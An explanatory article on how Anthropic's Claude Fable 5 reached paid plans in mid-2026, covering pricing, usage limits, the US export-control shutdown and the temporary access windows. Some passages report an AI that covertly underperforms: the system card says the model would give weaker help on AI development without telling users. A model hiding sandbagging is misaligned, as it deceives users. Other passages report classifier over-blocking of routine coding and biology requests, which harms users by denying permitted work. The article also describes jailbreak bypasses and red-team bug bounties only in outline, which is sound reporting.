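# How Claude Fable 5 Came to Paid Plans in July 2026

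## Fable 5 and how Claude subscriptions limit use

On 20 July 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, made Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model at the time, a standard part of its more expensive subscriptions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, subscribers on Max plans and people with premium Team seats could use up to half of their weekly usage limit on the model at no extra cost. Pro subscribers and people with standard Team seats had to pay for it with usage credits, which are prepaid money for use beyond what a plan includes, at the prices developers pay. Anthropic promised them a one-time $100 credit in an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*. The decision ended six weeks in which Anthropic launched the model, shut it down under a US export-control order, restored it, and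 twice kept it in subscriptions past an announced cutoff.

### The model and its price per token

Until April 2026, the most capable Claude models belonged to a tier called Opus. Anthropic then announced a stronger class, Mythos. It gave the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, because models of this class are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released the next model of the class as Claude Fable 5, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, for approved organisations only. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 has safety classifiers, separate AI systems that stop it from answering risky requests and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is the next most capable Claude model, and Pro, Max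 and Team subscribers already had access to it.

Fable 5 performed best on long tasks. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) that earlier models sometimes lost track of what they were doing partway through a complex task, and that customers could now leave a project running overnight. The payments company Stripe, an early tester, used Fable 5 to complete a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

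Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports test results from June 2026, which were strongest in programming. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in actively maintained software, Fable 5 scored 80%, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. FrontierCode is stricter, since its graders check test coverage and coding practice as well as whether a patch works. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on its Diamond subset, and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. The gap was much narrower on GDPval-AA, a test of real-world professional work that rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. Fable 5 scored 1932 and Opus 4.8 scored 1890. A 42-point lead means winning about 56% of head-to-head comparisons under the usual Elo formula.

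The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with 64.9 points, about five ahead of GPT-5.5. The Decoder noted in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* that this score was only 5.7% better than Opus 4.8's, and that a full run of the index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 against $4,970 with Opus 4.8. An average over ten tests is a poor guide to a model whose advantage is in long, difficult work. The improvement would probably have been hard to notice in short questions but obvious in large programming jobs. The subscribers with most to gain from Fable 5 were therefore likely those who already used the most computing.

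The bill doubled because Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. It charges developers by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one, and charges more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). These prices are called API rates because developers reach the models through an application programming interface, or API. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. A coding job that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 thus costs $30 with Fable 5 and $15 with Opus 4.8, before any discount for text the system has stored from an earlier step. Anthropic also described Fable 5 as more token-efficient than its predecessors, which would reduce the difference. It evidently did not on the Artificial Analysis tests, where the bill was exactly twice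 that of Opus 4.8.

### The plans in July 2026

Most people who use Claude never pay these rates, because they have a free account or a subscription at a fixed monthly price. *Choosing a Claude plan* listed four options for individuals: Free, Pro and two levels of Max. Organisations could buy a Team or Enterprise plan, where each user needs a seat (a licence for one named person). The Team prices date from January 2026, when Anthropic lowered them and added a discount for premium seats paid for yearly (*Updates to Claude Team*, 2026).

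| Plan | Price per month (US) | Use per five-hour session, compared with Pro | Fable 5 from 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | At most one fifth at peak hours | None |
| Pro | $20, or $200 a year | 1 | Through usage credits |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 times | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 times | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Team, standard seat | $25, or $20 with annual billing | 1.25 times | Through usage credits |
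| Team, premium seat | $125, or $100 with annual billing | 6.25 times | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Seat-based Enterprise, standard seat | Flat fee per seat | Allowance per seat | Through usage credits, if the organisation allows them |
| Seat-based Enterprise, premium seat | Flat fee per seat | Allowance per seat | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Usage-based Enterprise | Seat fee plus all use at API rates | No allowance | At API rates |

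Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* gives the session allowances for Max as multiples of Pro's, and its *What is the Team plan?* does the same for Team seats. Dividing each monthly price by its multiple gives $20 per Pro-sized session allowance for Pro, Max 5x and both kinds of Team seat, but $10 for Max 20x. The lower price makes Max 20x the natural choice for the heaviest users.

A Team plan needs at least two members and can have up to 150 seats. A company can mix the two kinds of seat, giving premium seats to the people who use Claude most. Limits apply to each member separately, so one member running out does not affect the others, and members cannot transfer unused allowance to each other.

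Anthropic bills Enterprise customers in one of two ways. On the older, seat-based plans, a company pays a flat fee for each standard or premium seat, which includes a usage allowance, much as on a Team plan. Anthropic no longer sells these seats to new customers and moves existing customers to the newer system when their contracts come up for renewal. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* explains that under the newer system, the seat fee covers only access, and the company pays for every token at API rates. Because heavier use adds to the company's bill, Anthropic has no need to ration use on these plans, though the company can set its own spending limits.

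The plans for individuals have changed since July. By November 2026, Max had a single level at $100, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, and another plan, Ultra, offered more use than Max.

### The five-hour limit and the weekly limit

Subscriptions with an allowance have two limits that apply at the same time. The five-hour limit caps use within one session and resets every five hours. The weekly limit caps total use for the week and resets at a fixed day and hour that Anthropic assigns to each account. A subscriber who works intensively for one morning may reach the five-hour limit with most of the week's allowance left, and then has to wait a few hours at most. Heavy use over many sessions will reach the weekly limit instead, and the wait can then last days. After reaching either limit, the subscriber can move to a larger plan, whose limits apply immediately, or continue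 on usage credits.

Anthropic has given approximate guidance on how much use a session allows. In late 2025 it told Pro subscribers to expect around 45 messages every five hours, and Max subscribers at least 225 or 900, depending on their plan level. These figures assumed fairly short conversations with one of the less demanding models. The number of messages subscribers actually get varies widely because some messages require much more computing than others.

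Claude processes the conversation so far each time it replies, so a one-line question at the end of a long exchange uses far more of the allowance than the same question in a new chat. Large attachments also use more, although documents stored in a project, Claude's shared folder for related chats, count for less when Claude consults them again. Web search and connections to other apps consume many tokens, so Anthropic advises subscribers to switch them off when a conversation does not need them.

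The choice of model and effort also affects how quickly a subscriber reaches the limits. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before and during its answer. Higher effort produces more tokens and so uses up the limits faster. Opus 4.8 runs at high effort unless the user changes it. Artificial Analysis noted at the June launch that Fable 5 consumed subscription limits at twice the rate of Opus, the same ratio as between their API prices. A subscriber who switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and kept working in the same way could expect the allowance to last about half as long. Lower effort could offset some of that difference. On FrontierCode, Fable 5 at medium effort still beat every other model at any setting.

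Web chat, the desktop app and Claude Code all count towards the same usage limits. Claude Code, a command-line tool that programmers use to have Claude work on their files, can use far more of the allowance than chat. A person chatting pauses to read and think about each reply, while Claude Code can read files, write changes, run tests and correct its own errors for hours on a single instruction. An afternoon of this can leave little for ordinary questions later in the week.

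Weekly limits were also higher than usual just before the July decision. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* gave subscribers on Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans 50% more weekly use in Claude Code from 13 May to 19 July 2026, with no change to the five-hour limit. Their weekly Claude Code allowance fell by a third when the promotion ended, the same day the new Fable 5 terms began.

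### Why Anthropic added weekly limits in 2025

Under a flat fee, the provider bears the cost of heavy use. Every reply takes computing time, but subscribers can keep requesting replies at no extra charge until they reach a limit. Light users therefore subsidize heavy ones, which is sustainable only if there are enough light users or if heavy use is restricted. Anthropic's *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage* explained the limits by noting that a model like Claude needs a lot of powerful computers, especially for long conversations and large attachments.

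Until August 2025, Claude subscriptions restricted use mainly through the five-hour limit. That was enough for people typing questions, because they stop to sleep and do other things. But a week contains more than 33 five-hour sessions, and Claude Code made it easy to run software in the background that could use every one of them.

On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced that weekly limits would begin a month later. In statements to subscribers and VentureBeat, it attributed the limits partly to people running Claude Code around the clock, which strained the system for everyone, and to others sharing accounts or reselling access against the rules. As an example of the expense, it said that "one user consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan" (Willison, 2025). Even $20,000 would equal a hundred months of fees. Anthropic did not specify the period, or whether it had valued the use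 at API rates or at its own cost. API rates presumably include a margin, so if it used them, its real loss was smaller than the figure suggests.

Anthropic estimated that the weekly limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, but many developers complained that the company was punishing ordinary customers for the conduct of a few. Under the limits, most subscribers on the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, a mid-range model, and 24 to 40 hours with Opus 4, then the most capable Claude model. A week has only 168 hours, so a subscriber could use the full Sonnet allowance only by running several copies of Claude Code at once. The Opus allowance was tighter, and its lower end was less than a full working week.

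Stark Insider (2025) reported that Opus 4 also had its own weekly cap, separate from the overall limit. A subscriber could therefore reach the cap on Opus 4, the best model, and still have plenty of use left on the others. Subscribers who reached a weekly limit could buy more use at API rates.

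## The June launch and the export-control shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone who paid for Claude on 9 June 2026. It expected demand to be very high and hard to predict, so it planned the subscription rollout in three stages. Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans would include the model at no extra cost through 22 June. On 23 June, Anthropic would remove it from those plans, and subscribers would need usage credits to keep using it. Anthropic aimed to make Fable 5 a standard part of subscriptions again once it had enough computing capacity.

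Anthropic gave no date for that return. It said it might extend the free period if capacity allowed, and it promised to tell users about any changes in advance. Developers and companies on usage-based Enterprise plans had full access from the first day with no end date, since they paid for every token.

### Safeguards at launch

The safety classifiers that set Fable 5 apart from Mythos 5 covered three subjects at launch. In cybersecurity, they blocked help with exploiting software flaws and with other parts of an attack, such as reconnaissance. In biology and chemistry, they blocked most requests. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough, because models had become better at scientific work. The classifiers also checked for distillation, the practice of collecting a model's answers in bulk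 to train a competing model.

Anthropic calls it a fallback when a classifier redirects a request to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice each time. This was a mild restriction for most subscribers, since Opus 4.8 had been the best model in their plan until that day.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. How often a user encountered the fallback would have depended on their work. A biologist would have seen it constantly, while someone drafting contracts might never have seen it. Because Anthropic counted sessions, the figure does not show how many requests fell back within a long coding job.

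Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, without discovering a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. The UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

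To catch them, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including requests that business customers sent through other companies' cloud platforms. It said it would not train models on this data or use it for anything except safety, would log all human access to it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

Another safeguard caused an argument within two days. Anthropic had disclosed in the system card, its technical report on the model, that Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing advanced language models and would not tell the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make this safeguard visible too. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covered the reversal in Fortune on 11 June, the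 day before the shutdown.

### How a nationality rule became a general shutdown

Accounts conflict on whether the US government had accepted the launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both sources were anonymous, and each gave an account that defended their own side.

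At 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence from the Commerce Department before it could give foreign nationals access, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply.

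CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes clear that Lutnick did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States as foreign, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off Americans abroad and left access open to foreign students and visitors in the United States, and a billing address does not establish citizenship.

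Business customers made the problem harder because many build Claude into their own software, which their employees and contractors may use without opening a Claude app. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the rule could also reach this indirect use. To block only the users the rule covered, Anthropic would have had to know the nationalities of its customers' users as well as its own users.

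Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. The cutoff took more than four hours. Willison (2026) could still use Fable 5 in the Claude app at 9:01pm, and then ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. This worked until 9:59pm, when he got an error message directing him to Opus 4.8. It was already 13 June in London, which may be why Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the suspension to the day after the directive.

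Anthropic withdrew the model three days after promising to announce changes ahead of time. It gave at most a few hours' notice and had received no more than that itself.

### The lost days and the refunds

The free period was to run for 14 days, from 9 to 22 June. Counting from midnight on 9 June, access lasted three days and 22 hours, or 28% of the time promised. The real figure is a little lower because Anthropic launched the model partway through that day. Subscribers had no access for the last ten days, from 13 to 22 June.

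Customers who had bought or upgraded a plan to get Fable 5 had the best claim to compensation, but they could expect little under Anthropic's ordinary policy. Under Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*, payments are non-refundable except where the company's consumer terms or the law provide otherwise. Customers in the UK and the European Economic Area may get a refund within 14 days of purchase, reduced according to how much they used the plan.

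Anthropic offered a prorated refund to customers who had upgraded after 9 June if they cancelled before 20 June, according to Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026), which relied on a Forbes report, described the offer as covering Pro, Max and Team subscribers who upgraded between 9 and 14 June. Both accounts are second-hand and differ slightly on who qualified, but they agree on the deadline.

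A prorated refund returns only the unused part of a payment. If Anthropic calculated it by the day, someone who paid $100 for Max 5x on 10 June and cancelled on 19 June would have received about $70 and lost the larger allowance for every other Claude model. Subscribers had to decide without knowing whether Fable 5 would return, because the deadline passed ten days before the government lifted the controls.

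Some customers had trouble getting even this much. Tech Times' *US Government Pulls Anthropic's Fable 5 Offline* (2026) reported that customers had to cancel through a desktop browser, and that anyone who had paid through Apple's App Store had to ask Apple. Some who had upgraded to Max complained that Anthropic offered only part of the price difference, ended their access and did not let them return to their old plan. Others said Anthropic had turned them down for cancelling too quickly. Tech Times did not establish how common these problems were.

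### The dispute over the order

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic understood the immediate worry to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic replied that the evidence did not justify the order. It said that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a process set by law, with clear rules and a technical basis, and said the order did not meet those conditions.

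On 30 June Anthropic published tests to support its case. The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had used a bypass to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same ones. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's least powerful models.

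If a Chinese model could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from Chinese intelligence, at least for this bypass. Anthropic ran the tests in its own defence, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could check the result. The tests could not rule out a more serious jailbreak. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal one, and it ranked the hacking abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards above those of all but the most skilled human experts. That is a serious reason for caution about releasing the model at all, but it applied just as much on 9 June, and the Amazon report added little to it.

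Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. Dawn reported that more than 80 executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The R Street Institute quoted a researcher who had read the findings and thought the questions put to Fable 5 were ones "normal defenders would ask AI". She called the government's response an own goal. Chatham House objected that the order also shut out defenders in allied countries. The European Union had obtained access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later.

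Lawyers disagreed about whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control law and on a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated access to an AI model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that existing law does not. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using a rule about specific countries to restrict all foreigners. But it thought the fear that foreign military intelligence would misuse the models had some factual basis, given their reported capabilities.

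Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but the essay in Harvard Law Review argues that someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The government could reply that distillation lets a foreign laboratory recover a model's abilities from its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

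The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. He also wrote that an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick had restricted the models themselves and had not identified any such item.

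Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. The first result came on 26 June and did not help subscribers. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. The government could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

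Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report any malicious activity. Subscribers could lose Fable 5 again. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

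Anthropic also offered to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It promised staff and computing power for joint research. In *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Baran (2026) counted 18 days from the order to its withdrawal.

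Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API on 1 July, with a temporary place in paid plans. Some websites gave a different sequence. Enterprise DNA (2026) wrongly reported that the model was offline only until about 18 June and moved behind usage credits on 23 June as planned. Anthropic gives the 1 July date, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which left Fable 5 restricted, independently rules out a return on the 18th.

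Enterprise DNA's own figures are also inconsistent. It estimated that subscribers had four to five days of access before 23 June, but a return on 18 June would have given them about nine. It probably assumed that Anthropic carried out the second stage of the launch plan on schedule, but no subscriber could use Fable 5 at any price on 23 June.

### What the new classifier changed

The model was more restricted when it returned. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier to stop the behaviour in the Amazon report, and said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

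Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. This is because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent but resemble dangerous ones. That creates a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. Fable 5 already had a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic considered the Amazon bypass to have gone no further than this margin. Blocking the bypass meant blocking more requests that resemble ordinary programming. Searching for security vulnerabilities is hard to separate from debugging, because a vulnerability is one kind of fault in code.

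A programmer whose request sets off the classifier still gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, so work can continue with a weaker model. Because Fable 5 had its clearest lead in programming, the extra false alarms affected the subscribers with the most reason to want it. Anthropic did not say how much more common false alarms would be. Its figure of under 5% of sessions dates from the launch and may be too low for the model that returned in July.

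Complaints followed within days. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes users who found coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions blocked. A columnist for the law firm Steptoe had already seen Fable 5 balk at routine patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products. After the model's return, the columnist thought it was "even touchier than before."

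The coding complaints match the change Anthropic had announced. The biology complaints are harder to explain, because Anthropic had announced no new restrictions there and most biology requests had fallen back to Opus 4.8 since the launch. Some users may have first run into the block in July, since they had the model for less than four days in June. Anthropic said it would work in the coming weeks on distinguishing real misuse from legitimate requests.

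## The temporary access windows of July

When Fable 5 returned to subscriptions on 1 July 2026, Anthropic planned to offer it for one week. The company extended the offer twice, both times on the last day, so subscribers kept the model without a break until 19 July. In each window, they could use up to half of their weekly usage limit on it.

| Access period | Announced | Time left before the previous cutoff | Plans that included Fable 5 |
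|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 July | 30 June | None (the model was offline) | Pro, Max, Team, premium Enterprise seats |
| 8–12 July | 7 July | A few hours | The same |
| 13–19 July | 12 July | At least two hours, less than a day | The same |
| From 20 July, with no end date | 17 July | More than two days | Max, premium Team seats, premium Enterprise seats |

### From one week to nineteen days

Anthropic announced the first window on 30 June, the day the government lifted the export controls. The terms were tighter than in June, when subscribers could spend their whole weekly limit on Fable 5. According to the technology site Noqta, the July offer covered only premium seats on seat-based Enterprise plans. People with standard Enterprise seats therefore needed usage credits from 1 July, almost three weeks before Pro subscribers did.

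The model was available in all the main Claude apps, including Claude Code. Subscribers who had used half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 could switch to another Claude model for the rest of the week or pay for more Fable 5 usage with credits. Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way* notes that the five-hour limit still applied, so nobody could use up the whole share in one sitting.

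On the morning of 7 July, subscribers still expected to lose the model at midnight Pacific Time, which Anthropic uses for its deadlines. At 6:19am Pacific, Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) warned that Pro subscribers would have only weaker models, such as Opus 4.8 and the new Sonnet 5, unless they paid by use. Anthropic changed its mind within the next 14 hours. At 8:12pm, the site published *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026). The new deadline was 11:59:59pm on Sunday 12 July, and subscribers kept their access automatically.

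On 12 July Anthropic moved the deadline again, to the same time on Sunday 19 July. Willison (2026) quoted the announcement in a post dated 12 July, and Android Authority's *Claude just delayed the Fable 5 paywall again* (2026) appeared at 10:08pm Pacific Time that day, nearly two hours before the old deadline. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal reported that the announcement came after the deadline had passed, in the early hours of 13 July. It probably mixed up its time zones, since the early hours of 13 July in India were the afternoon of 12 July in California.

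### How much notice subscribers had

At the June launch, Anthropic had promised to tell users about changes in advance, and in July it narrowly kept that promise. Subscribers had a week's notice of the 7 July and 19 July cutoffs and five days' notice of the 12 July cutoff. Everyone had lost the model without warning on 12 June, but that did not happen again in July. Twice, Anthropic announced at the last moment that it would not go through with a cutoff.

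Announcing an extension late does less harm than announcing a withdrawal late, but it still inconveniences people who plan ahead. A subscriber who rushed to finish a project by 7 July, or bought credits to keep working after that date, turned out to have five more days.

The extensions also made each new deadline harder to believe. On 13 July Android Authority gave 19 July as the cutoff and added that another twist would not be surprising. Enterprise DNA advised its business readers to plan as if pay-by-use pricing would last for the foreseeable future and to treat any improvement as a bonus. That assumption proved correct for Pro subscribers but not for Max subscribers.

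Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic had not publicly explained why the extensions were so short. Shortly before the 7 July cutoff, Thariq Shihipar, a Claude Code engineer, repeated on X that the model would return to standard plans when capacity allowed, but gave no date.

### How much use subscribers got

Both extensions were generous compared with the terms of 30 June. Anthropic had originally offered seven days of included use, and the extensions raised that to 19 at no extra charge.

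The July windows look less generous when compared with the launch offer. In June Anthropic had promised subscribers 14 days with no special cap, or two weeks' worth of their full limit. They got just under four days before the shutdown, or a little over half a week's worth if they spread their use evenly. The first July window added seven days at half the limit, or another half week's worth. If Anthropic had stopped on 7 July, subscribers would have received about half of the use it had promised at launch. The two extensions brought the total to about 1.9 weeks' worth by 19 July, which roughly made up for the use lost to the shutdown.

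These figures are averages, and a subscriber who worked intensively in the first days of June could have used a full week's limit before the shutdown. Anthropic also reset usage limits for all its users around the time of the second extension, which gave anyone who had run out a new allowance.

The extra days went to people who were still subscribed in July, so customers who bought a plan in June to use Fable 5 and cancelled during the shutdown did not benefit.

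### The separate increase in Claude Code limits

During the same weeks, a promotion that had begun on 13 May was also raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. This increase was easy to confuse with the 50% figure for Fable 5, which only capped how much of the weekly limit subscribers could use on that model. Anthropic states on its help page for Fable models that subscribers do not get 50% more use of them.

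Suppose a subscriber's standard weekly allowance in Claude Code was 100 units, and the promotion raised it to 150. If the Fable 5 share was half of the raised limit, the subscriber could use up to 75 units on Fable 5 and could use the other 75 only on other models. Without the promotion, the maximum for Fable 5 would have been 50 units.

Eligible subscribers received the increase automatically, wherever they used Claude Code. Limits in ordinary chat and in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, stayed the same.

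Anthropic had planned to end the promotion on 13 July. On 12 July, it announced an extension to 19 July, along with another week of Fable 5 for subscribers. Ending the promotion then would have cut the weekly Claude Code allowance by a third on 20 July. The Decoder expected this cut and described the lasting Fable 5 terms as 50% of limits that Anthropic had already reduced.

Anthropic extended the promotion again, this time to 31 August, according to its revised help page, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*. The cut therefore did not come in July, and Claude Code users still had their higher limits when the new Fable 5 terms began.

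By late August Anthropic had extended the promotion four times, according to Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits*, and many users had come to think of the higher limit as normal. The company then announced that a permanent 25% increase would replace it on 14 September. In the example above, the allowance would go from 150 units to 125, a drop of 17%. Anthropic announced the permanent increase in its main post on X and the drop in a reply. Users added a Community Note, a correction that readers can attach to a post, to make sure others saw the drop.

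### What people complained about

Android Authority attributed the first extension to a backlash over how early the 7 July cutoff came. The site had complained that morning that Anthropic was giving subscribers one week when it had promised two at launch. The complaint was fair overall. It overstated the shortfall by leaving out the days subscribers had in June, but understated it by calling the July access unrestricted when the cap had halved it.

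Others objected to paying for a plan that was about to lose its best model. Android Authority compared it to paying for Amazon Prime Video and finding that the film you wanted to watch costs extra. On 18 July Willison asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. In a newspaper column of 14 July, *Claude's new pricing could change how we pay for AI*, Meredith (2026) warned that this kind of pricing could spread and that Claude users were only the first to face it.

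The strength of this objection depends on when a customer subscribed. Someone who joined before 9 June had bought a plan whose best model was Opus 4.8, which they would have kept after a cutoff. People who upgraded in July had been told that the offer was temporary. Customers who upgraded at the launch had the best case, as they expected two weeks of full access and hoped that Anthropic would soon make the model standard.

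The repeated deadlines annoyed some users. Free Press Journal described people on X who welcomed the second extension but asked why Anthropic did not make Fable 5 a permanent part of their plans. Willison also argued for permanent access on 12 July. He thought OpenAI, which had just released the competing GPT-5.6 Sol, was winning customers purely because nobody knew how long Fable 5 would stay. He gave no figures for how many customers had switched.

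The deadlines also led people to rush. On 18 July Willison wrote that many had been losing sleep trying to get the most out of Fable 5 before their access ended, and that it was nice not to have to worry about the "Fablepocalypse" any more. The five-hour limit may have made this worse, because a subscriber with a lot of unused allowance on the last day could not use it all in an afternoon and had to come back after each reset, possibly late at night.

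Posts and columns like these do not measure opinion among subscribers, because the people who write them tend to use AI heavily and follow announcements closely. Someone who asks Claude a few questions a week may not have noticed that access to Fable 5 had a deadline.

### The announcement of 17 July

On Friday 17 July, while the third window was still running, Anthropic announced the lasting terms, which would begin on Monday 20 July. Max plans and premium Team seats would keep Fable 5, while Pro and standard Team subscribers would move to usage credits, starting with the one-time $100.

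Five days earlier, Anthropic had told all of these subscribers that they would need credits after 19 July. It now dropped that requirement for Max and premium seats but kept it for everyone else. Subscribers on the cheaper plans had some reason to expect another extension, because two earlier cutoffs had not taken effect. The announcement left them a weekend to decide whether to pay for a larger plan.

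Some of the first reactions missed this division. Willison's headline on 18 July said that Fable 5 was now permanent, but he then added a note that the $20 plan would still not include it. The Decoder wrote that Pro and standard Team subscribers were effectively losing access, and doubted that the $100 would last long. It also reported that Anthropic had acknowledged that the changes had frustrated users.

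On 20 July Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) welcomed the end of temporary extensions and suggested that certainty might be worth as much to subscribers as the model itself. That argument was easier to make for Max subscribers, who could now plan around a fixed weekly share. Pro subscribers also knew their terms, but their included access had ended at 11:59:59pm the night before.

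## The 50% cap on Max plans and premium seats

From 20 July 2026, Max subscribers and people with premium seats could spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 at no extra cost. Anthropic had applied the same cap since 1 July, but the arrangement no longer had an end date.

In the announcement, which Willison quoted, Anthropic named only Max and Team Premium plans. The newsletter Roo (2026), published within hours, pointed out that this left out premium seats on seat-based Enterprise plans and advised companies to check with Anthropic. Anthropic does list those seats on its help page for Fable models, with the same share. Even with a premium seat, a member may find Fable 5 missing from the menu, because the owner of a Team or Enterprise account decides which models its members can use.

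### One weekly limit for all models

The 50% cap limits Fable 5 usage but does not reserve any for it. All Claude models draw on the same weekly limit. Anthropic does not publish limits in units, but suppose the weekly limit is 100 units. A subscriber could then use at most 50 on Fable 5. If the subscriber has already used 70 on other models, only 30 remain for Fable 5.

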